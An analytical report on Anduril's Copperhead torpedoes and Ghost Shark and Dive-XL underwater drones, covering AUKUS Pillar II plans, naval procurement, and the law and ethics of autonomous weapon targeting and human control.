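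The same calculation casts doubt on TWZ's statement that both Copperheads are substantially lighter than the Navy torpedoes. The statement holds for the larger one, which would weigh between 600 and 1,200 kilograms, but the smaller one could weigh about as much as a Mk 54, or only half as much.

### Cheap torpedoes for large fleets

Anduril argues that existing torpedoes cost too much and take too long to build for fleets of drones. Arnott told Lariosa that manufacturers of existing torpedoes produce 100 to 200 a year, while Anduril is designing its facilities to make thousands of Copperheads, though he told TWZ "very high hundreds to 1000s". If Australia had 24 Ghost Sharks and put 24 small torpedoes in each, it would need 576 to fill them once. At 100 to 200 a year, that would take about three to six years, even if Australia received every torpedo produced.

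The hull is deliberately boxy. Arnott says flat-sided hulls are easier to stamp out than cylinders. They also pack better, since round torpedoes stacked in a square grid leave about a fifth of the space empty. He also claims that, with Anduril's software, the box is "more stable and faster in water than the legacy designs". That claim needs evidence, because a square body has about 13% more surface than a round one of the same volume, which normally means more friction.

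The press release also describes torpedo production as "frozen in Cold War-era designs", which is only partly fair. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, confirms that the first Mk 48 entered service in 1972, but also describes new software and guidance upgrades, developed jointly with Australia. Anduril advertises the ability to improve a seeker through software as an advantage of Copperhead, but the Mk 48 already has some of that ability.

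A cheaper torpedo can get more hits for the same money even if it misses more often. The cost per hit is the price divided by the chance of hitting. If a Mk 48 costs $5 million and hits 80% of the time, each hit costs $6.25 million, and a $1 million Copperhead would match that by hitting only 16% of the time. These hit rates and the Copperhead price are invented, because Anduril has released neither. The calculation also leaves out the cost of the drone that carries the weapon. A Dive-XL that travelled for two weeks with six such torpedoes would hit about one ship, and the first miss might warn the other ships. A low price therefore helps most if Anduril saves money on the hull and the production line. If it saves on the sonar seeker, or on the seeker's ability to ignore decoys, the lost hits could outweigh the savings.

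### Tests so far

Arnott said in April 2025 that Copperhead had already been in the water. The first public footage appeared on 25 April 2026. The Aviationist's *Anduril Shows Copperhead-500M Autonomous Underwater Munition’s Testing* (2026) describes a 16-second clip of the weapon moving just below the surface. Anduril said the vehicle "broke internal speed records" and made sharp manoeuvres in high seas, but did not give its speed or the date or place of the test. A blue band marked the vehicle as inert, and the clip shows neither a target nor an operator.

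The footage is decent evidence that a full-size Copperhead-500M can travel underwater and steer. By December 2026 there was no public record of a sale, a launch from a drone or a shot with a live warhead. The Ghost Shark payloads that Australia showed in October did not include a torpedo.

On 13 September 2026, the Royal Navy's 12-metre uncrewed submarine Excalibur fired an exercise Mk 48, the torpedo Anduril wants to undercut, on a test range in Scotland (Allison, 2026, *British drone submarine fires torpedo off Scotland*). Neither Britain nor the United States had launched a torpedo from an uncrewed submarine before. *Royal Navy successfully launches US Mk 48 torpedo from uncrewed submersible* (Barrett, 2026) calls the launch "still just a proof of concept". The engineers were mainly checking that the weapon and the vehicle worked together mechanically, electrically and in software.

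This weakens Anduril's argument that existing torpedoes are too closely tied to crewed submarines and warships. Its argument about quantity still holds, since each Mk 48 weighs 1.7 tonnes (Szondy, 2026, *US and UK achieve historic first with drone submarine torpedo launch*) and Excalibur displaces only 19 tonnes. Anduril may benefit either way, because the follow-on project, CUTLASS, will use its Dive-XL (Naval Today, 2026, *UK's uncrewed submarine fires torpedo in historic AUKUS trial*).

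Rafidiarimanda (2026), in *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway*, notes that Ukraine has already used explosive underwater drones against the Russian fleet. Copperhead would therefore not be the first underwater drone weapon used in combat. Anduril makes the narrower claim that Copperhead-M is the first torpedo built for launch from autonomous vehicles.

### From a sound to an alert

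Before anyone can fire a torpedo, something has to find a target and report it to a person or a machine. Anduril demonstrated both steps in 2026 at Lanternfish, an exercise that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States held in Virginia, Washington state and waters off south-western Australia. The Royal Navy (2026) describes six weeks of practice at protecting seabed infrastructure but does not mention Anduril, so the details of its role come from a company press release in Seapower, *Anduril Tracks Underwater Threats at US Navy Lanternfish Exercise* (2026).

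An AUV playing the intruder moved through a channel. Sea Spear, a portable sonar made by Ultra Maritime and attached to Seabed Sentry, detected, tracked and classified it. Seabed Sentry passed the track to Lattice, which sent it to the US Navy's command system. Seconds after the detection, an operator in the Navy's Unmanned Operations Center saw the intruder on a screen and could respond. No person had to relay the information, and Anduril says neither side had to write custom software.

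Anduril describes the chain in the exercise as a "kill chain from detection to alert" and mentions no weapon. It also gives no figures for missed intruders or false alarms, which would matter a great deal if the next step were firing a weapon. Suppose the sonar tracks 500 harmless objects a day and misclassifies 1% of them as threats. An operator can check and dismiss the five false alerts, but a system that fired on every alert would attack five harmless objects a day.

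The press release argues that harbours need protection from small, cheap AUVs, but it reports that Sea Spear consistently detected "medium and large-diameter" ones. Small vehicles are harder to find, and the published results don't show how well Sea Spear detected them.

### When the launching vehicle is out of contact

Human control is easier in a harbour, where the sensors are close to shore and the operator has a working link. A Dive-XL in a distant strait may have no link, because radio does not reach it underwater and sound is slow and easy to overhear. It could raise a mast to contact an operator for approval and risk being detected, or hold fire until it regains contact and lose the target. Alternatively, people could approve an attack before it leaves.

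Arnott told TWZ that in the last arrangement, the operator sets the conditions for an attack and approves a "safety volume", the region of water where the weapon may act. He said the weapon can select its own targets within those limits.

The older an approval is, the less of the decision a person has made. Suppose an officer approves an attack on a particular ship, which then sails on at 15 knots. An hour later it could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,400 square kilometres. Unless the drone has followed it the whole time, the weapon now has to identify the ship, and the officer has in effect approved an attack on any ship that sounds like it.

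The Pentagon's rules depend on this distinction. Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, reissued in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups such as a particular flotilla, that an operator has selected. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", along with realistic testing and limits on time and area. It doesn't ban either kind of weapon or require a person to approve every shot.

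Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons don't, but if they are on an uncrewed vehicle that loses contact, they must not select new targets on their own. Arnott's description could fit either category. Copperhead-M is semi-autonomous if the operator picks a flotilla and the weapon chooses a ship within it, but it is autonomous, and would normally need the senior review, if the operator approves "enemy submarines in this strait until Friday".

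Australia's 2019 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons described a "system of control" that runs from legal review and design through testing, training and rules of engagement to the choice of targets. Under this approach, a person need not be watching at the moment of attack if the earlier controls work. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires Australia to check whether a new weapon would be lawful before using it.

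### Mines and the 1907 convention

Directive 3000.09 does not cover mines, although a modern mine can detect a certain kind of ship by its sound and explode without human approval. The distinction between mines and torpedoes has been unclear for decades. From 1979 the US Navy had CAPTOR, a moored mine that released a homing torpedo when it detected a submarine. A Copperhead-M that waited in an area for a target, which TWZ considers possible if its endurance allows, would do a similar job but would probably fall under the directive as a torpedo.

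The older law, Hague Convention VIII of 1907, covers torpedoes and mines together. Delegates wrote it after drifting mines from the Russo-Japanese War had sunk civilian ships. It bans torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing their target and anchored contact mines that stay live after breaking loose. It also bans unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them.

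Copperhead-M would therefore have to make its warhead safe at the end of a failed run, which anyone hoping to recover and reuse it would want anyway. Neither rule clearly limits how long a torpedo may lie in wait, because a waiting torpedo has not yet missed a target and is not a contact mine. Applying the one-hour limit by analogy would remove most of the military value of waiting.

Ghost Shark's mines raise a more immediate problem, because Australia has approved them for use. The convention requires countries using anchored contact mines to take every possible precaution for peaceful shipping, and to warn the public about unwatched minefields as soon as military needs permit. After the war, each side has to remove the mines it laid. Most modern mines react to sound, magnetism or pressure, and many lie on the bottom, so the convention doesn't strictly cover them. The San Remo Manual, a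 1994 restatement of naval law by legal experts, extends similar duties to mines in general.

A minefield laid by a drone can stay secret for longer than one laid by a ship, which delays the warning. The drone's record of where the mines are may also be less accurate. Anduril lists a navigation error of 0.02% of distance travelled for Dive-LD, so a vehicle would be about 600 metres off after 3,000 kilometres without a GPS fix. Raising an antenna to get a fix before laying the mines would correct this, at some risk of discovery.

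### Who is responsible?

Trae Stephens, Anduril's co-founder and chairman, has said that an accountable person should be in the loop for every decision that could involve lethal force. In a 2024 talk at Pepperdine University, Luckey argued that refusing to give weapons autonomy is not the moral choice, because a landmine can't distinguish a school bus from a tank. In this view, a weapon that can recognise its target is an improvement, and the person who sends it remains responsible.

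The comparison with mines is fair but limited. A torpedo that can rule out a ferry as a target is better than a mine that can't. But a mine stays where it was laid, while a drone can carry torpedoes to places where a navy would never have laid mines. Even if each weapon distinguishes targets better, navies could make more mistakes overall if they use many more weapons.

However, Anduril also calls for defences that respond "at machine speed" and are not "built around humans" in its Lanternfish press release. That is easier to accept for intercepting a small drone near a pier than for attacking a crewed vessel, but Anduril doesn't make that distinction.

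Few critics have written about Copperhead specifically. The OECD's *Anduril Unveils AI-Driven Copperhead AUVs with Potential Military Impact* (2025) lists the launch as an "AI hazard", with death and injury among the possible harms, but any torpedo carries those risks. The philosopher Robert Sparrow raised a more serious objection to autonomous weapons in general in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that when a machine selects the target, it may be unfair to blame the officer who sent it, the programmer or anyone else for a wrong choice. Anduril can name an accountable person, but that person approved a description of a target and never saw the ship. It may also be impossible to cancel the attack once the torpedo is under water.

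Defenders can reply that commanders already answer for weapons they can't call back, including mines and torpedoes that home in on a target after launch. An officer who can't foresee what a weapon will do in a crowded strait shouldn't launch it, and is to blame for doing so. This seems right, but to foresee that, the officer must know how often the weapon confuses a warship with a tanker, or an enemy submarine with a neutral one. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For Copperhead-M, an officer would need error rates from trials among real shipping, with decoys and background noise, and Anduril has not published any.

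## What AUKUS governments plan to do with underwater drones

AUKUS is a security pact that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced in September 2021. Under Pillar I, Australia is to get nuclear-powered submarines with conventional weapons. Pillar II covers joint work on other military technology, including underwater drones, artificial intelligence and hypersonic missiles.

### Submarines in the 2030s, drones now

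Australia has six diesel-electric Collins-class submarines, the oldest of which entered service in 1996. The Australian Government's *2026 Integrated Investment Program* sets out its plan to replace them. Australia will buy three American Virginia-class submarines from the early 2030s, with an option to seek two more. It will also build a new class, SSN-AUKUS, based on a British design, and the navy should receive the first Australian-built one in the early 2040s. Until then Australia will keep the Collins class in service, and up to four American submarines and one British one will rotate through a base near Perth from 2027.

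In May 2026 the three defence ministers backed a plan for all three Virginia-class submarines to be second-hand, instead of a mix of new and used, according to the Australian Submarine Agency's *AUKUS Defence Ministers’ meeting held in Singapore* (2026). Buying one version simplifies spare parts and training, but a used submarine has fewer years of service left.

Navies usually need about three submarines to keep one at sea, because the others are in maintenance or training. Even if every submarine arrives on time, Australia will have roughly one nuclear-powered submarine of its own on patrol for much of the 2030s, plus one or two ageing Collins boats. Anduril is already producing Ghost Shark in Sydney.

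Australia's 2026 National Defence Strategy, published in April, calls for more self-reliance. The accompanying investment programme allocates A$425 billion over ten years and lists undersea warfare first among its priorities, according to Defence Ministers' *2026 National Defence Strategy and Integrated Investment Program* (2026). Most of the undersea money goes to crewed submarines.

| | Planned, 2026–27 to 2035–36 | Of which approved |
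|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-powered submarines and infrastructure | A$71–96 billion | A$11 billion |
| Collins-class submarines | A$7.8–11 billion | A$0.8 billion |
| Undersea warfare and uncrewed systems | A$4.8–5.8 billion | A$1.8 billion |

Drones and related systems therefore get about 5% of the A$94–130 billion that Australia plans to spend on undersea warfare. The approved A$1.8 billion is barely more than the value of the Ghost Shark contract, so much of the growth beyond that fleet probably depends on decisions the government hasn't made yet. An even larger share of the submarine money still needs approval, so the wait isn't a sign that the government is hesitant about drones.

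The programme uses three uncrewed vehicles for different jobs. Ghost Shark is for long-range surveillance, strike and logistics. Speartooth, a smaller underwater drone from the Australian company C2 Robotics, does similar work at shorter range and can reach places Ghost Shark cannot. Bluebottle, of which Australia plans to have 55, is a surface vessel that runs on solar, wind and wave power and monitors activity above and below the water. The Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, finds the maritime plans largely unchanged since 2024, with nuclear-powered submarines still central but more emphasis on large underwater drones.

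### Can drones fill the gap?

The Australian Government calls uncrewed systems a "force multiplier for crewed platforms", and Anduril's Arnott similarly says that robots are needed to "supplement the crewed systems" (Fletcher, 2026, *US Navy partners with Anduril to develop XL underwater vessel*). Officials don't claim that a fleet of Ghost Sharks would fill the gap until the Virginia-class submarines arrive.

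The drones' range and speed support the official position. Ghost Shark's range and speed are secret, but Anduril advertises a range of more than 2,000 nautical miles (3,700 kilometres) for Dive-XL, the drone it is based on. The Lombok Strait, one of the main routes through Indonesia, is about 1,700 kilometres from Darwin. A Dive-XL could go there and back with 300 kilometres to spare, enough for about two days of slow patrol. At 3.4 knots, the average speed of Anduril's AUVs so far, the journey would take 11 days each way. The drone could stay longer if it rested on the seabed or a ship carried it part of the way. A nuclear-powered submarine could reach the strait in about two days at 20 knots, and would run out of food long before fuel.

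The table compares the two for particular missions, assuming that Ghost Shark cruises at a few knots like Anduril's other AUVs.

| Mission | Ghost Shark | Virginia-class submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Watching a strait | Suitable, though sending a report may reveal it | Suitable, but ties up a scarce vessel |
| Laying mines or leaving supplies | Suitable, with no crew at risk | Possible, with a crew at risk |
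| Following warships at 20 knots | Too slow | Suitable |
| Hunting submarines | Might listen at a chokepoint, but can't chase | One of its main tasks |
| Firing cruise missiles at land targets | No announced capability | Carries Tomahawk missiles |
| Handling an unexpected crisis | Limited to its software and earlier orders | The captain can judge the situation |

Drones can fill part of the gap, mainly in surveillance and minelaying. If Australia had 24 Ghost Sharks and kept a third of them at sea, those eight could watch chokepoints that its few crewed submarines could not all cover at once, which would free the crewed submarines for work that needs speed or judgement. But the drones would be too slow to chase a fast warship, however many weapons they carried.

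The balance between crewed and uncrewed vessels may shift. In October 2025, Hammond was asked whether the navy would become mostly uncrewed. He replied that the advantages of scale "will drive us in that direction", according to a transcript from Defence Ministers. He expected swarms of drones to work alongside a smaller number of crewed vessels. Navies can also accept the loss of a drone more easily than the loss of a crewed submarine such as a Virginia. After Iran captured a Dive-LD, Luckey called the drone a "mass-produced attritable submarine", Binnie reported.

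### Sharing payloads instead of vehicles

On 30 May 2026 the three defence ministers announced the first "signature project" under Pillar II. It will develop payloads and supporting systems for the underwater drones that each country already has or plans to buy. The UK Government's *AUKUS Pillar II fact sheet* (2026) describes two phases. In the first, each country will develop its own payloads, focusing on a different kind of effect, and make them work on its partners' vehicles. In the second, the three countries will develop and produce payloads together. The project also includes shared technical standards and common control systems. Deliveries are due to begin in 2027.

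A common standard could save a lot of engineering work. Suppose the three navies have four types of drone and ten payloads. Fitting every payload to every drone separately would take 40 integration projects. If they all used the same connections and software messages, engineers would need to adapt each drone and each payload only once, for a total of 14 projects.

In practice the saving would be smaller. A payload for a 12-metre drone may not fit inside a 6-metre one, and a heavy payload changes how a vehicle floats. After dropping a one-tonne mine, for example, a drone has to take on water or shift its balance to avoid rising. Each combination of drone and payload would still need some testing at sea, and more if the payload is a weapon.

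Inside Unmanned Systems' *AUKUS Launches First Pillar II Signature Project in Undersea Autonomy* describes communication as a central problem because groups of underwater drones need reliable links for human oversight. The article lists sonars, communications sensors, mines and torpedoes as likely payloads, with the weapons under human control.

It is hard to tell how much of the money is new. John Healey, the British defence secretary, committed more than £150 million, and Marles said all three countries were putting "real money" into the project, according to Defence Ministers (2026). But David Nockels, who leads Pillar II work in the Australian Department of Defence, said in the department's *AUKUS (Advanced Capabilities) Webinar* in June that Australia would pay for its part from the existing investment programme. He said Australia would concentrate at first on payloads already under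 consideration for its own forces, and that the three countries were still settling the final list. Starting with these payloads makes the 2027 date more credible, but it also means the first AUKUS payloads may be ones Australia would have bought anyway.

### What Maritime Big Play has tested

Maritime Big Play is a series of exercises in which the three countries try out drones and other systems together. In late 2025 they tested about 30 pieces of industry equipment off Australia's east coast, and Speartooth carried payloads from all three countries. The signature project is meant to make arrangements like this routine.

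Nockels also described a 2025 test in which an operating centre in Australia controlled the Royal Navy's Excalibur in British waters. Covering the distance is the easier part of the problem, because a satellite or cable can carry a command around the world in under a second. The harder part is getting the command through the last stretch of water, where radio doesn't work and sound is slow. Nockels did not say whether Excalibur was submerged or had an antenna above the surface when it received its orders. The test does show that governments can overcome a real obstacle between them, which is giving one navy access to another's vehicle and control software.

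In another trial, the AUKUS countries and Japan used underwater sound to give a drone new tasks without making it surface. Nockels gave no range, data rate or failure rate, but a new task can be a very short message, so it could get through on a link far too slow for sonar images.

The latest exercise, Maritime Big Play Pacific, took place off San Diego in October 2026. *AUKUS partners test autonomous maritime systems off California* (Singsit, 2026) reports that it included both crewed and autonomous systems. Australia's defence ministers announced beforehand that the exercise would include some payloads for Ghost Shark, Speartooth and Bluebottle, but did not say which payloads.

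Newsroom America's *UK Defence Firms Showcase Underwater Tech at AUKUS Maritime Big Play* (2026) describes software that two British companies showed at the event, which addresses the communication problem in different ways. SEA's planning tool uses data about the water to predict how well acoustic messages will get through. Layers of different temperature and saltiness bend sound, so a message may reach a drone 10 kilometres away and miss one at 5. DAS's software lets a group of drones divide up tasks with less direction from a command centre. If one drone fails, the others could in principle take over its search area without waiting for orders.

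The published results show little except that the demonstrations happened. The British account has no figures for how accurate SEA's predictions were or how many tasks the AUVs completed after losing contact. Without those figures, it is impossible to say whether the software is ready for a real mission.

The evidence on how quickly companies can connect their systems is somewhat better. At a multinational exercise off California on 5–8 October, Britain's SubSea Craft and America's Naval Systems combined a surface drone with an underwater one. Marine Technology News' *SubSea Craft, NSI Demonstrate Autonomous Systems in Maritime Exercise* (2026) reports that, after initial planning and design, they integrated, tested and demonstrated the pair within 48 hours. Joining two systems for a demonstration is much easier than keeping them reliable for years, but 48 hours is fast for equipment from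 two countries.

### Has Pillar II delivered anything?

Critics often say that Pillar II produced little or nothing in its first five years. Healey said when he announced the signature project that for too long the partners "talked too much and delivered too little". Nockels said the criticism "could not be further from the truth" and that much of the work is classified.

His reply may be true, but outsiders can't check it. The examples he could give are mostly trials of things like drones, quantum clocks and hypersonic vehicles. The strongest example of something in use is software that helps crews find submarines in data from sonobuoys, the floating sensors that aircraft drop into the sea. The Australian Government says the three countries are using this software in operations.

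Pillar II has also let companies in the three countries exchange most military technology without individual export licences since 2024. Nockels said Australian exporters had sent more than A$460 million of goods and technology to the other two countries this way. An excluded list still blocks some items, and the governments are trying to shorten it.

On the public record, the critics are right about equipment and too harsh about everything else. Whether Pillar II meets its 2027 deadline will be easier to judge. It will have delivered what it promised if a British payload is working on an Australian navy drone by the end of that year, but not if there has only been another demonstration.

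### The US Navy moves from Orca to CAMP

In the United States, the main rival to Anduril's large underwater drones has been Boeing's Orca. The Government Accountability Office's 2022 audit found that Orca was three years late and US$242 million, or 64%, over its original cost estimate. That implies a total of about US$620 million, or US$124 million for each of the five vehicles, including design. The auditors criticised the Navy for letting Boeing start building without first showing that it was ready.

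Boeing delivered a test Orca in 2023, and the Navy expected the first of five production vehicles in early 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *Anduril self-funds robot submarine testing to court US customers*. Defense Daily's *Spending Plan Outlines How Navy Seeks To Expand UUV Production* reports that the Pentagon has since confirmed it is moving away from Orca. But the U.S. Department of War's *FY 2026 Mandatory Funding Allocation Plan* sets aside US$1.3 billion to expand production of underwater drones.

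Orca has a diesel generator that recharges its batteries when it can get air, and Boeing has advertised a range of up to 6,500 nautical miles, about three times Dive-XL's. Dive-XL runs on batteries alone, so it never has to come up for air. Arnott told Breaking Defense that rival vehicles were "a bit more exotic" and much more expensive, but he did not give a price for Dive-XL.

The Navy is now looking for a simpler vehicle through the Combat Autonomous Maritime Platform (CAMP) project, which it runs with the DIU. Fletcher reports that the 2025 request was for a vehicle that could navigate without GPS, dive below 200 metres, leave payloads on the seabed and travel by ordinary freight. Army Recognition describes missions of 1,000 nautical miles. In March 2026 Anduril became the first company to win a place in the project, according to Defense Daily's *Anduril Nabs First Spot In DIU’s XLUUV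 Prototype Effort*.

Anduril said the choice followed "the longest XL-AUV demonstration conducted to date". In its press release, carried in Naval News' *DIU and U.S. Navy select Anduril for XL-AUV program*, Anduril did not say how long the demonstration lasted, how far the vehicle went or whether it stayed submerged. The last voyage with a published duration lasted 100 hours, off California in late 2024. Anduril paid for it and used a vehicle without mission equipment. At the time, Arnott said a fully submerged trip of more than 1,000 nautical miles was months or even weeks away.

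By Anduril's own count, its AUVs had covered 42,355 kilometres in 6,752 hours by March 2026, an average of 3.4 knots. At that speed, a vehicle would cover about 340 nautical miles in 100 hours, a third of the distance CAMP requires. It would take 12 days to travel 1,000 nautical miles and almost 25 to travel 2,000. RINA gives 2,000 nautical miles as Dive-XL's "maximum demonstrated range", but that figure can't come from the 100-hour voyage, because the vehicle would have had to average 20 knots. Anduril may have completed a much longer trip later, and publishing its duration would settle the question.

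CAMP should provide a better test, because Anduril agreed to carry out a long demonstration under realistic conditions within four months of receiving its contract. Neither the company nor the Navy appears to have announced a result by early December 2026.

Anduril also has competition. In July the DIU selected Kongsberg and Oceaneering, which had competed with Dive-LD two years earlier, to work on an extra-large vehicle for CAMP. Marine Technology News' *KONGSBERG, Oceaneering to Support Autonomous Defense Combat Program for XLUUV* (2026) describes their task as concept and design work. Anduril is ahead because it already has vehicles in the water, but the Navy has not ordered a fleet from anyone.

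### Britain's Type 93

Britain is at an earlier stage. Excalibur, built by the Plymouth company MSubs, is a single experimental vehicle. The Royal Navy plans to follow it with an operational class of large underwater drones called Type 93, but Shephard reported in late November 2026 that Britain was still developing its requirements. Anduril UK would offer Dive-XL, which it could first show to the Royal Navy through the CUTLASS torpedo project.

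If Anduril won the contracts for large drones in all three countries, the navies could share payloads and spare parts much more easily, but they would also share any weakness in the design. A software fault or security breach could put all their large drones out of service, and an enemy who learned to recognise one by its sound could recognise the others more easily.

### How Australian is Ghost Shark?

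Australian ministers present Ghost Shark as proof of the value of "sovereign capability", yet its maker belongs to an American company. A useful standard for sovereign capability is the Australian Government's goal of an industry that can "produce, adapt, sustain and replenish" the most important weapons, especially in a war.

Ghost Shark does well on local production. Australians helped design it, the factory is in Sydney, and the navy chose the payloads. Anduril's American owners put money into the factory before there was a fleet contract, which a small Australian company might have struggled to do. If relations with the parent company broke down, the building and its trained workers would still be in Australia.

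Australia's ability to adapt Ghost Shark is less certain. To change how the vehicle behaves, the navy needs access to its software and the right to modify it. The public doesn't know whether Australia owns the source code, holds a copy or has to ask Anduril for each change. If Australia can build the hull but can't update the software, its enemies could learn how the fleet behaves and Australia would be unable to change it.

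If Ghost Shark depends on American parts, Australia could struggle to get them in a war. When Australia needed more vehicles, the United States would probably want the same parts, and the US Defense Production Act lets Washington put its own military orders first at US factories. A large stock in Australia or a second supplier would help, but neither the Australian government nor Anduril has said where the important components come from.

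Australia's control over Ghost Shark is most clearly limited when it comes to exports. Conroy told reporters that deciding who may buy it is "a partnership between us and Anduril" and that any sale must be in the national interest. But US export law generally still applies to American military technology after another country has built it into a product. If Ghost Shark contains such technology, Australia can refuse a sale to Japan, for example, but needs US approval to allow one.

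Supporters of the arrangement can point out that Australia already accepts far more dependence on the United States in buying Virginia-class submarines. US law requires the president to certify to Congress that the sale will not weaken the US Navy's undersea forces. A drone made in Sydney is a modest risk by comparison, and waiting for a wholly Australian equivalent could leave the Australian navy with no drone of that size for years.

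That is a good reason to buy Ghost Shark, but it only weakly supports calling it sovereign. If the submarines might arrive late or come with political conditions, drones are most valuable when Australia can use them without anyone else's permission. That depends on software rights and spare parts, and the government could disclose the terms for both without revealing how the vehicle performs.

Speartooth gives Australia some protection because it comes from an Australian company, but it is too small to replace Ghost Shark on long missions. The signature project might help more. If payloads become interchangeable, Australia could keep its mines, sensors and launchers and put them in another company's vehicle. Anduril would then have to compete for the next order, even if it had built the entire first fleet.
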